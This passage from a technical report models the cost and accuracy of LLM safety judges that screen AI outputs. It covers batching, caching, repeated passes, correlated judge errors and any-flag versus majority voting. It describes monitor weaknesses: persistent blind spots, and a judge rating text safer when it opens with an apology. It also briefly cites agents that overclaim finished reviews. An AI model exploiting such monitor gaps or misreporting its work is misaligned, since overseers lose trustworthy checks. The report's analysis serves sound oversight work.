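A judge that gives only a batch-level verdict needs a second stage. Suppose the developer sends every output in a flagged batch back to the judge, one per call, at S + L tokens each. If the judge never errs, the cost per output is

S/k + L + (1 − (1 − p)^k)(S + L).

For small kp, the probability in brackets is close to kp. *Group testing with nested pools* (2020) shows that this kind of linear approximation gives an upper bound on the true cost and comes close to it when p is small. The derivative is then −S/k² + p(S + L), which is zero at

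k ≈ √(S / ((S + L)p)).

If the outputs are so short that L is negligible, S cancels and the formula reduces to Dorfman's 1/√p. Longer outputs make the best batch smaller, because a retest requires reading the output again, while batching saves only instruction tokens. In the running example, the formula gives √(2,000 / (2,500 × 0.001)) = √800, or about 28, instead of 32. The exact minimum is 640 tokens per output at a batch size of 29, less than a tenth of a token below the figure for 28. With outputs of 5,000 tokens, the best size would be about 17.

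The highest prevalence at which batching pays also falls, from Dorfman's 30.7% to about 22.5% in the running example.

### False alarms and the cost of following them up

The judge in the running example falsely flags 1% of safe outputs. Suppose each safe output in a batch has its own 1% chance of making the judge flag the batch. The judge then flags about 27% of batches of 28, although fewer than 3% of all batches that size contain an unsafe output. Each falsely flagged batch sends all 28 outputs to a retest.

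In the formula, p becomes p + f, or 0.011:

k ≈ √(2,000 / (2,500 × 0.011)) = 8.5.

The best batch size is therefore 8 or 9, and token use rises to about 959 per output. Prevalence now hardly matters because the false-alarm rate is so much larger. Halving prevalence to 0.05% raises the optimal size only from 8.5 to 8.7.

The usual model for laboratories, used in *A robust pooled testing approach to expand COVID-19 screening capacity*, instead assumes that a clean pool has the same chance of a false positive whatever its size. The best pool size is then approximately 1/√(p(Se + Sp − 1)). With the judge's error rates, this gives 33.5, slightly more than the 31.6 for an error-free test, because a positive pool that the test misses is not retested. The same change to the token formula raises the best batch size from 28 to 30.

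| Procedure | Assumed false alarms | Batch size | Tokens per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-level verdict, single retests | None, and no misses | 28 | 640 |
| Batch-level verdict, single retests | 1% of clean batches at any size | 30 | 657 |
| Batch-level verdict, single retests | 1% per safe output, adding up | 9 | 959 |
| Item-level verdicts, single recheck of flagged outputs | 1% of safe outputs | 32 | 590 |

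The best batch size is thus 9 or 30, depending on how false alarms grow with k. The adding-up assumption seems more natural if the judge effectively checks each output and answers yes when any looks bad. A judge might also raise its threshold for flagging as the batch grows. A developer can test this easily by submitting batches of known safe outputs at several sizes and counting the yes answers.

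With item-level verdicts, a false alarm affects only one output. If the judge's error rates stay constant, rechecking all flagged outputs one at a time takes 0.01089 × 2,500, or about 27 tokens per output judged, at every batch size. The rechecks therefore don't create an optimal batch size, and the total number of tokens is lower than for any of the batch-level procedures. Batch-level verdicts make sense only if they are more accurate or save a lot of output tokens.

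The error rates may not stay constant. In the abstract-screening study by Hida and colleagues, Llama 3.3 included 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points more abstracts in batches of 20 when relevant ones were rare. A safety judge with the same tendency would add 88 to 263 tokens of rechecking per output, which is about as many as, or more than, the 100 tokens of instructions per output at that batch size.

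### Cached instructions

Prompt caching is another way to avoid paying full price for the same instructions 100,000 times. The provider stores the model's intermediate computations for the beginning of a prompt. When a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses them, and the provider bills those tokens at a fraction c of the normal price. The outputs to be judged are new each time, so they still cost the full price.

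Xie and Alanwar compare the costs per output:

| Procedure | Formula | Tokens per output at c = 0.1, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One output per call, cached instructions | cS + L | 700 |
| Batch, uncached instructions | S/k + L | 580 |
| Batch, cached instructions | cS/k + L | 508 |

Caching alone cuts the cost from 2,500 to 700 tokens per output and keeps each output in its own prompt. Single judging with a cache is cheaper than batching without one when c is less than 1/k. At c = 0.1, that means batches of fewer than 10. If both use the cache, single judging costs 192 tokens more per output than a batch of 25. Over the whole collection, the difference is the price of 19.2 million tokens, or $1.92 on Claude Haiku 5.5. That seems worth paying to avoid interference, which changed more than a tenth of decisions on harm in Xie and Alanwar's smaller models.

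Current prices for cached tokens often make single judging even more attractive. Anthropic charges 0.1 times the normal input price for most models, 0.05 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges 0.1 times the normal price for most models from GPT-5.6 onwards and 0.05 times for four newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra. At 0.025 times the normal price, single judging costs 550 tokens per output, less than 10% more than the 502 for a cached batch of 25.

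The instructions must be long enough to qualify, however:

| Model | Shortest cacheable prefix | One output per call | Batch of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 512 tokens | 700 | 508 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 512 tokens | 600 | 504 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 512 tokens | 550 | 502 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,024 tokens | 600 | 504 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4,096 tokens | 2,500, uncached | 580, uncached |
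| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,096 tokens | 2,500, uncached | 580, uncached |

Google sets a minimum of 4,096 tokens for the Gemini 3 models it lists and 2,048 for Gemini 2.5, so the running example's 2,000 tokens fall short on all of them. If the instructions are too short, Anthropic processes the request at the normal price and returns no error, so a developer who doesn't check the usage figures might not notice that nothing was cached. Lengthening the instructions can save money. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a prompt that grows from 2,000 to 4,096 tokens with useful examples costs only 410 tokens per call once cached. OpenAI's guide gives the general rule that, over many calls, lengthening a prefix to the minimum M saves money if the original is longer than about cM.

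Storing the instructions in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price for the shortest lifetime, which is five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Every reuse renews the entry, so the surcharge hardly matters in a continuous run of 100,000 calls. If the calls are further apart than the cache's lifetime, each one incurs the surcharge and caching raises the bill.

The shared text has to come first in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the request after the items and would need reordering. In OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onwards, text in the interface's top-level instructions field is also added after the input and is billed in full every time, so reusable instructions belong in a developer message at the start.

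Parallel calls can also miss the cache. Anthropic makes a stored prefix available only once the first response has begun, so a developer with thousands of requests should send one and wait for its response to begin before sending the rest. OpenAI keeps cache entries on individual machines, and when traffic is heavy, some requests can go to a machine that has no copy. If 5% of calls miss the cache and pay the storage price, the effective c rises from 0.1 to about 0.16, and single judging costs 815 tokens per output instead of 700.

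Anthropic's cache price can be combined with its half-price batch-processing service, which keeps each request separate. The batch discount applies equally to prompts with one output and prompts with 25, so it doesn't change their relative cost. Developers who run an open model on their own hardware can reuse prefixes of any length, which makes c nearly zero, as Xie and Alanwar note.

Caching also reduces the best batch size for Dorfman's two-stage method, because cS replaces S throughout the formula. At c = 0.1, the best size falls from 28 to 17 without false alarms, and from 8 or 9 to 5 with false alarms.

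### Output and reasoning tokens

The judge also writes text, which costs more per token than the text it reads. The ratio is five to one for all current Claude models, and Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, a price comparison by a benchmarking firm, lists the same ratio for GPT-6.2 Astra. If u(k) is the number of tokens the judge writes per output, the cost becomes

S/k + L + 5u(k).

A short verdict on one item, including its identifier, might take 10 output tokens, which cost as much as 50 input tokens. That is nearly as much as each item's share of the instructions costs at a batch size of 32. Having the judge report only violations avoids most of this cost. A 100-token explanation for every verdict would cost as much as reading the output being judged.

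Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can cost far more. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 13 benchmarks with 1, 5, 10 or 15 questions per prompt. Average reasoning fell from 2,950 tokens per question with one question to about 1,270 with five and 710 with 15, so most of the drop came by five questions. At the five-to-one ratio, going from one question to 15 saves the equivalent of 11,200 input tokens per question, while sharing the running example's instructions among 15 outputs would save only 1,867. For a judge that reasons at length, batching could therefore save money mainly by shortening the reasoning.

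Average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, so the shorter reasoning did no visible harm. Part of the gain arose because models asked one question at a time sometimes used up their whole token budget without answering, which counted as an error. For DeepSeek-R1, over a third of the average gain came from one benchmark, where its accuracy rose from 71% to 97% while o1's barely changed. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions are closer to a safety verdict, o1's reasoning fell from 1,167 tokens to 268 and its accuracy rose from 89% to 91%, a difference of two questions out of 100.

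These benchmarks don't measure how often a model overlooks a rare violation, and a judge that thinks less about each output may well miss more of the subtle violations. Developers could also save reasoning tokens while judging outputs one at a time, because both Anthropic and OpenAI let them lower a model's reasoning effort. Srivastava and colleagues tried a written limit of 100 tokens, but the models either ignored it or became less accurate. The researchers used default settings for both models, so they didn't test whether batching beats single judging at lower effort.

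### Putting a price on misses

Choosing a batch size only to minimise tokens can favour sizes at which the judge misses more, because a batch it wrongly clears gets no follow-up. A judge that answers no to every batch uses no follow-up tokens. Haber, Malinovsky and Albert (2020), in *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-Time in Disease Identification?*, point out the same problem in blood testing. An infected pool that tests negative gets no retests, so if sensitivity falls with pool size, the pool size with the fewest tests may also miss many infections.

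Xu and colleagues choose the batch size that minimises the ratio of cost to accuracy. As the batch grows, the ratio first falls because more items share the same instructions, then rises because accuracy deteriorates, giving a V-shaped curve with a clear minimum. This works for sorting news or solving mathematics problems. For rare violations, the ratio would barely change even if the judge missed far more of them, since missing all 100 unsafe outputs instead of 10 lowers accuracy by only 0.09 points. Doubling the batch from 100 to 200 saves about 2% of tokens, so minimising the ratio would select the larger batch even if the judge caught no violations in it.

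An older approach gives misses a price of their own. Haber and colleagues trace it to Graff and Roeloffs, who in 1972 minimised a weighted sum of tests, false alarms and misses. For item-level verdicts, let H be the harm of one missed output, expressed in input tokens. The expected cost per output is then

S/k + L + H·p·m(k).

Suppose that the miss rate rises in a straight line, by b for each output added to the batch. Setting the derivative −S/k² + Hpb to zero gives

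k = √(S / (Hpb)).

An H of 10 million tokens corresponds to $1 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $80 on Claude Fable 5.2. At that value, if the miss rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per added output, then b = 0.001 and Hpb = 10. The best batch size is √200, or about 14.

| Batch size | Tokens read per output | Expected misses out of 100 | Cost of misses per output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
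| 1 | 2,500 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 900 | 10.4 | 1,040 | 1,940 |
| 14 | 643 | 11.3 | 1,130 | 1,773 |
| 32 | 563 | 13.1 | 1,310 | 1,873 |
| 100 | 520 | 19.9 | 1,990 | 2,510 |

As in Dorfman's formula, the optimal batch size is proportional to 1/√p, where p is the prevalence. Higher prevalence favors smaller batches in a laboratory because it leads to more retests, and here because it gives the judge more unsafe outputs to miss. At a prevalence of 1%, the best batch size would be 4 or 5. The optimum does not depend on the length of the outputs, because the judge reads each one once at any batch size. It also does not depend on the miss rate for single outputs, so a poor judge and a good one have the same best batch size if their miss rates rise equally fast as batches grow.

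If the false alarm rate also rises with batch size, by a per added output, rechecking uses more tokens and the best batch size becomes k = √(S / (Hpb + a(S + L))). An increase of 0.1 points per output would reduce the best batch from 14 to about 13. The reduction would be larger if people did the rechecking, because their time costs more than 2,500 tokens per flag.

Caching matters more. At c = 0.1, the best batch size falls to 4 or 5, with a total of 1,580 tokens per output. Single judging with cached instructions totals 1,700, less than the 1,773 of the best uncached batch, and adds no misses. Even a batch of two stops being worthwhile when a miss does enough harm. It saves half the cost of the instructions, or cS/2, and adds Hpb in expected harm. With these numbers, the break-even harm is 100 million tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5, or $10 per miss. On Claude Fable 5.2, which has a larger cache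 discount, it is $200 per miss. Many safety violations would probably cost a company more than that, though the break-even values depend heavily on the assumed slope.

### Below the cliff

The square-root formula depends on the miss rate rising steadily with batch size, but measured curves often look different. If the miss rate is flat up to some size and then jumps, the total cost falls up to that size and then jumps too. The best batch size is then just below the jump, whatever the prevalence, provided that the jump adds more to the total cost than larger batches would still save on instructions.

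In the abstract-screening study by Fagerberg and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's miss rate was 1% in batches of 100 and 12% in batches of 200. If a safety judge had those miss rates in the running example, with H still at 10 million tokens, going from 100 to 200 would save 10 tokens per output on instructions and add 1,100 in expected harm. A developer should therefore choose a batch size well below the point where the miss rate rises sharply. Going from 100 down to 50 adds only 20 tokens per output.

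The miss rate can also fall before it rises. *SCBO* (2026) describes a method that groups similar survey questions in one prompt to predict people's answers. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy improved up to about 8 to 16 questions per prompt and then levelled off or declined slightly, while tokens per question kept falling. If a judge's miss rate behaved that way, the best batch would be at least as large as the one with the lowest miss rate, and neither S nor H could make it better to judge outputs one at a time.

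Developers who don't want to assign a weight to harm can limit error rates instead. Haber and colleagues argue that the weights in a combined objective are subjective and hard to justify medically. They recommend minimising the number of tests subject to a minimum sensitivity and specificity. For item-level verdicts, where a larger batch always uses fewer tokens, this means taking the largest batch that meets the limits. With the straight-line miss rate above and a limit of 12%, that is a batch of 21 items. A limit is easier to explain than a weight, but someone still has to make a value judgment about why 12% is acceptable and 13% is not.

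### Inputs to measure

The developer can count S and L directly. The provider's usage figures give the number of cached, uncached and written tokens, and a trial run shows how u(k) and the share of unreadable responses change with batch size. Prevalence is harder to estimate when violations are rare, but the square root reduces the effect of an error, so overestimating p by a factor of four only halves the calculated batch size. In the straight-line example, using batches of 7 instead of 14 would raise the total cost by about 4%.

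The false-alarm rate needs measuring at each candidate batch size on outputs known to be safe, which is easy because safe outputs are plentiful. The miss rate is harder to measure. With the assumed slope, it rises from 10% at a batch size of 1 to 13.1% at 32. Detecting that difference at twice its standard error takes about 850 known unsafe outputs at each batch size if the samples are separate, more than eight times as many as the running example contains. Measuring only at 1 and 32 would also not reveal a sharp rise in the miss rate between or beyond those sizes.

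Haber and colleagues found a similar obstacle in laboratories, where only the largest screening programmes can gather samples big enough to measure a pooled test's error rates. A developer with too few unsafe examples to measure m(k) can still estimate m(1) from a smaller set and judge outputs one at a time with cached instructions.

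## Replicate passes and why their errors do not simply multiply

A batched pass takes little compute, so a developer who worries about misses can judge every output again. Under the any-flag rule, an output is flagged if at least one pass flags it. The residual misses are the unsafe outputs that no pass has flagged.

Suppose batching raises the miss rate in the running example from 10% to 20%. If every unsafe output has a 20% chance of being missed on each pass, independently of the other passes, then r passes all miss it with probability 0.2^r. Of the 100 unsafe outputs, an average of 20 would be missed after one pass, 4 after two and 0.8 after three. Three batched passes would then miss far fewer than one pass that judges outputs singly, which misses 10.

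This calculation assumes that all unsafe outputs are equally hard to detect, which is not true in practice. Extra passes rarely catch outputs that the judge nearly always misses. The calculations below are original to this report unless a source is named.

### Unequal chances of detection

Let q be the probability that a single pass flags a particular unsafe output. If the passes are independent for that output, all r of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^r, so the expected number of residual misses is

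N × p × E[(1 − q)^r],

where E stands for the average over all unsafe outputs. This is never less than the figure for equal chances, N × p × (1 − E[q])^r, because (1 − q)^r is a convex function of q (Jensen's inequality). Take two outputs, one that the judge always flags and one that it flags 60% of the time. On average it misses 20%, but two passes leave an average of (0 + 0.16)/2 = 8% unflagged, twice the 4% that independence at the average rate would give.

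For a fuller example, let q follow a Beta(0.8, 0.2) distribution. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1, and this one has an average of 0.8, with most of its weight near the two ends. About 59 of the 100 unsafe outputs have a chance of detection above 90%, and about 4 have a chance below 10%. The average works out as a product with one factor per pass:

E[(1 − q)^r] = (0.2/1) × (1.2/2) × (2.2/3) × … × ((r − 0.8)/r).

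The last factor equals 1 − 0.8/r, so pass r finds a fraction 0.8/r of the unsafe outputs that earlier passes missed. The first pass finds 80% of them, the second 40%, the third 27% and the tenth 8%. The fraction falls because earlier passes have already flagged the easy outputs, even though the judge is as good on the tenth pass as on the first.

| Passes | Missed out of 100, equal chances | Missed, Beta(0.8, 0.2) | Missed, one in nine never detected |
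|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 5.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 3.4 | 11.1 |

The Beta column falls slowly because the logarithm of the product is roughly −0.8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/r), and the sum in brackets grows like the logarithm of r. The product therefore falls approximately as 0.218 × r^(−0.8). Cutting the misses to a tenth takes about 18 times as many passes. Getting below one expected miss takes 47 passes, compared with three if the chances were equal.

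The same mathematics describes a model that attempts a hard problem repeatedly until it succeeds. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the exact formula for a Beta distribution, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law for any distribution that itself follows a power law near zero. Only the shape near zero matters because, after many passes, the outputs still unflagged are mostly those with q below about 1/r. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves the converse, that a power-law decline implies a power-law tail of very hard cases.

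If the judge never detects some of the unsafe outputs, the miss rate eventually stops falling as passes are added. In the last column of the table, one unsafe output in nine has q = 0 and the judge misses each of the others 10% of the time. This column matches the Beta column after one and two passes, so a developer who has run only two passes can't tell whether a third would help a little or hardly at all.

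*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) suggests how large this hard group might be. It tested Jev, a safety judge that attaches a probability to each verdict. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%, and a newer version confidently passed 29. Two other safety classifiers, set to refer the same share of cases for a further check, confidently passed 10.9% and 12.4%. But when the cut-off for confidence rose to 99%, only 1.9% of the harmful responses still passed confidently. Most of the hard group therefore seem to have a very low chance of being caught on each pass, rather than no chance, at least if the developer lets the judge sample its verdicts. A judge that always returns its most likely verdict would pass all 30 every time.

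### What each kind of repetition changes

A second pass helps only if something in it differs from the first, and the developer can choose what.

| Repetition | What it averages out | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt again | Random sampling and rounding noise | Order, neighbours, wording and the judge's blind spots |
| The same batch in a new order | Effects of order and slot as well | Neighbours, wording and blind spots |
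| New random batches | Effects of particular neighbours as well | The general effect of judging in batches, wording and blind spots |
| A reworded rule | Dependence on one phrasing | Anything the judge misreads under every phrasing |
| Another judge model | Blind spots of one model | Blind spots that the models share, and faults in the rule |

### The same prompt again

The most direct measurement of repeated misses comes from literature screening. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had GPT-5.4 screen 1,131 abstracts, in files of about 100 records, for a review on the social meaning of gaze. They then repeated the whole procedure unchanged. Of the 316 records known to be eligible, the first run missed 55 and the second missed 54. Both runs missed 40 of the same records, compared with about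 9 if their errors had been independent.

The second run therefore found only 15 of the first run's 55 misses, or 27%, which is worse than the 40% in the Beta example. The real figure could be even lower, because the researchers could identify an eligible record only if at least one of four workflows had kept it (two human ones, a Gemini run and the first GPT-5.4 run). Records that all four missed aren't counted.

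Other repeated runs show that so little changes because judges give most items the same verdict every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each of 774 AI agents that had left a review incomplete admitted it. It judged each case eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them.

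*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found more variation in two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority verdict for that pair. The verdict never changed for about a third of the pairs, but for eight of the 29, more than 20% of verdicts went against the majority. These figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and showed them in random order. A Beta distribution with most of its weight at the ends would produce this split between very stable and very unstable pairs.

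A judge can also repeat the same wrong verdict. Most of the 11 safety judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested gave almost identical verdicts on a rerun, and the three least consistent changed only 3.1% to 5.7% of theirs. Yet most of the 11 also rated a text as safer when it opened with an apology, a bias that repeating the prompt would reproduce.

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, estimated how much a forecast is distorted by assuming that checkers approve all bad replies at the same rate. In their system, several identical checkers vote on a chatbot's reply, and the chatbot writes a new one if too few approve. In one test, the chatbot had to keep a password secret, and a reply needed four approvals out of six. The forecast was that 2.2% of accepted replies would be unsafe under the same-rate assumption,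 and 4.2% if each bad reply had its own rate. The measured figure was 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 4.5%. In a second test, on a mathematics problem, the same-rate forecast of 15.5% was closer to the measured 15.6% than the other forecast of 17.2%.

The two forecasts diverge much more at low failure rates. For the mathematics problem, each tenfold reduction in failures adds 3.84 times the cost of an unchecked reply if approval rates are equal, and 9.91 times if they differ. Watts and Sokol prove that failures in their system can still fall exponentially with cost if some safe reply has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. But their chatbot can replace a doubtful reply with a new one. Someone checking a fixed collection of outputs cannot, and an unsafe output that the judge nearly always approves stays in the collection.

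### New orders and new batches

A judge's verdicts can be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on how the prompt is arranged. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 14 judge models on pairs of answers. On one of its two benchmarks, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent across repeated runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992, but it changed 18.9% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, more than any other model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower alpha of 0.958 but changed only 3.8%. Rerunning Qwen's prompts without swapping the answers would have made its verdicts look more reliable than they were.

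Xie and Alanwar measured how much voting helps when items are judged in batches. They started from the decisions that changed when they divided the same items into new random batches. They then had the judge process each batch in several orders and took a majority vote for each item. Three orders left 71% to 76% of the changes, five left 60% to 69%, and nine left 52% to 60%, at nine times the cost. So many changes remained partly because each item had the same neighbours in every order. A majority vote also removes noise slowly, since it ignores how close each verdict was. Even if the neighbours had no effect, Xie and Alanwar's model predicts that nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the changes.

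Using new batches also varies each item's neighbours, but the majority vote then tends towards the verdict the judge typically gives in a batch, which may differ from its verdict on the item alone. Verdicts from a single random batch differed from single-item verdicts on 10.9% to 19.8% of decisions. The majority verdict from fifteen batches still differed on 8.4% to 17.8%. Some of this difference arose because judges flagged a different share of items in batches, and adjusting the cut-off to correct for this reduced the range to 7.9% to 13.5%.

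These figures count disagreements with the single-item verdict, which can itself be wrong, so they don't measure misses. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the majority verdict from fifteen batches disagreed with the single-item verdict, the majority matched the human label more than half the time. Xie and Alanwar combined passes by majority vote or by averaging the judge's probabilities, and their results don't show how many harmful comments would have been caught by flagging every comment that any pass flagged.

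Their figures do allow a rough estimate of how much such a rule would flag. Gemma-4-E4B flagged about 31% of comments in batches, and about 13% of its decisions changed from one partition to the next. If it flags the same share each time, about half of the changed decisions are new flags, so the any-flag rule over two partitions would flag about 37.5%. That is still less than the 49% it flagged in a single pass when it judged comments one at a time.

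### Rewording and other judges

To compare the remaining kinds of repetition, it helps to have a formula for two passes. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss an unsafe output is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two passes each have a miss rate of 20%, the probability that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the Beta example, ρ is 0.5, so both passes miss 12 times out of 100. The table applies the formula to published correlations.

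| Pair of judgments | Error correlation | Missed out of 100 after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 4 |
| A frontier model and a small open one | 0.07 | 5.1 |
| Ten judges made from five small open models | 0.21 | 7.4 |
| One model trained twice with different random seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 | 9.8 to 10.2 |
| Nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 10.2 |
| Judges from the same model family | 0.53 | 12.5 |
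| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 run twice on the same files | 0.68 | 14.9 |

The last correlation follows from Figalová and colleagues' counts of missed records. The others include errors in both directions and come from tasks other than finding rare violations, so the right-hand column is only a guide to the size of the effect.

Four of the correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had judges choose the better of two responses. Its three frontier models, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark but made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, less than their average individual accuracy of 71%. Using judges from several companies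 gave little protection, since frontier models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were (0.40).

Small open models make many more mistakes than frontier models, but the errors of the two groups have a low correlation. Going by the average accuracies and correlations in the study, two frontier judges would both be wrong on about 5.3% of items, and a frontier judge paired with a small one on about 4.8%. The small model is therefore a slightly better second opinion than another frontier model if only shared errors count, though as a safety judge it would probably raise many more false alarms.

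Rewording the prompt seems to help less than changing the model. Hossain and colleagues found that judges given different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges given the same style. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and concluded that a new prompt adds little compared with a new family. But rewording does change verdicts. In Yagubyan's test on ten questions, an equivalent prompt reversed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. A reworded rule might therefore catch some violations that were missed because of the original phrasing, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it would catch most of the others.

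*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It made changes that should not affect the verdict and recorded the clear-cut items on which each of four safety judges flipped its verdict. For any two judges, the items on which both flipped made up less than 20% of the items on which at least one did. The paper takes this as a sign that the flips are roughly independent and that a vote could remove many of them. That is plausible for judges that flip around 30% of their verdicts, because independent flips at that rate would overlap by about 18%. At a rate of 10%, an overlap of 20% would be nearly four times what independence predicts. In either case, the result covers only unstable verdicts, not violations that a judge passes every time.

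Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items each labeled by 100 people. The models were wrong about 32% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carry as much information as 2.18 independent ones. On some of the 51 items, the models may have chosen a reasonable reading that most annotators did not share, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

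These results also test the Beta distribution, which was chosen above for convenience. A Beta distribution with the same average error rate and correlation predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 47 items and all nine right on about 288. The actual counts were 51 and 290, so the distribution's general form fits real judges well, although its parameters will differ from task to task.

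In Figalová and colleagues' data, under the any-flag rule, adding a second GPT-5.4 run to the first reduced the misses from 55 to 40. Adding a Gemini 3 run instead reduced them to 21, and adding the lead reviewer's screening reduced them to 9, about the number expected if the reviewer's errors were independent of GPT-5.4's. This comparison favours Gemini and the reviewer, because records they found helped to define the list of eligible ones, and the same reviewer later decided which records were eligible. Both pairings also kept more of the abstracts for closer reading. GPT-5.4 and the reviewer kept 57% and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 73%, compared with 48% for the two GPT-5.4 runs.

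### Any-flag or majority

Majority voting, the usual way to combine judges, is poorly suited to finding rare violations. If a judge detects an unsafe output 40% of the time, the any-flag rule catches it over three independent passes with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. A majority vote needs at least two flags, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.35, so it is less likely to catch the output than a single pass. With five passes, the probability falls to 0.32, because adding votes makes the result more likely to match the judge's most frequent verdict, which is wrong for this output.

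Any-flag has the opposite weakness, because one mistaken pass is enough to flag a safe output. If each pass falsely flags 1% of safe outputs, independently of the others, three passes together flag 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% of them.

| Rule | Missed out of 100, equal chances | Missed, Beta(0.8, 0.2) | False alarms, independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 20 | 20 | 999 |
| Any-flag, three passes | 0.8 | 8.8 | 2,967 |
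| Majority of three passes | 10.4 | 18.4 | 30 |

In the Beta case, taking the majority of three passes hardly reduces the misses. More passes can't bring them below about 17, the number of unsafe outputs that the judge detects less than half the time. But majority voting removes nearly all the false alarms, so it is a reasonable choice where a false accusation does more harm than a miss.

The 2,967 false alarms are close to a worst case. A judge that misses the same unsafe outputs on every pass probably also flags some of the same safe outputs every time, and each of those counts as only one false alarm. With a correlation of 0.5 between false alarms on different passes, three passes would flag about 1.8% of safe outputs, or 1,820.

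Experiments with real judges show the same trade-off. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used language models to identify members of the public among speakers at council meetings. Of the combinations it tried, an any-flag pair had the highest recall (0.854), a pair that had to agree had the highest precision (0.930), and majority voting had the best balance of the two. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) accepted AI-written database queries only if every judge on a panel approved, which amounts to an any-flag rule for faulty queries. Some single judges approved more than 60% of the faulty queries. Panels of four or five approved far fewer, but they also rejected more correct ones. Results also varied among panels of the same size, depending on which models they contained.

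Correlated errors limit the value of majority voting even where it suits the task. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and used a third of the computation.

### Three batched passes or one single-output pass

At the running example's token counts, an uncached batch of 25 uses 580 tokens per output. Three such passes use 1,740 tokens per output and, in the Beta case, miss 8.8 unsafe outputs. One pass with a single output per prompt and cached instructions uses 700 tokens per output and misses 10. The three batched passes therefore use about 2.5 times as many tokens to catch 1.2 more unsafe outputs, and they may triple the false alarms. If the errors were independent, the three passes would miss only 0.8 unsafe outputs, and the extra tokens might well be worth it.

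A developer willing to use about that many tokens could instead judge each output on its own twice, which takes 1,400 tokens. This leaves 5.5 misses at the Beta example's correlation of 0.5, and 7.1 at the 0.68 measured for GPT-5.4. Using a different model for the second pass might reduce misses further.

All of this depends on the assumption that batching doubles the miss rate. If the miss rate stayed at 10% in batches of 25, three batched passes with the same correlation of 0.5 would leave about 3.9 misses, and one batched pass would miss no more than the single-output pass while using 120 fewer tokens.

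## Bounding the unsafe outputs that remain undetected

The residual misses calculated so far are expected values. In the Beta example, two batched passes leave 12 of the 100 unsafe outputs unflagged on average, but a developer about to release the outputs wants to know how many could remain in this particular collection, which requires an upper bound with a stated confidence. A procedure gives a 95% upper bound if, whatever the true number of misses, the figure it reports is at least that number in at least 95% of cases.

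The average number of missed unsafe outputs and an upper bound on that number differ even if the developer knows the miss rate exactly. If a judge misses each of 100 unsafe outputs with 10% probability, independently of the others, it misses 10 on average, but a bound that holds in 95% of runs has to be at least 15. Usually the developer has only an estimate of the miss rate, which raises the bound further.

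The examples below continue with two batched passes that each miss 20 unsafe outputs, including 12 that both miss. If each pass also flags 1% of safe outputs, independently of the other, about 98,000 outputs remain that neither has flagged, called the cleared outputs. The figures in this example are original calculations.

### What holds without independence

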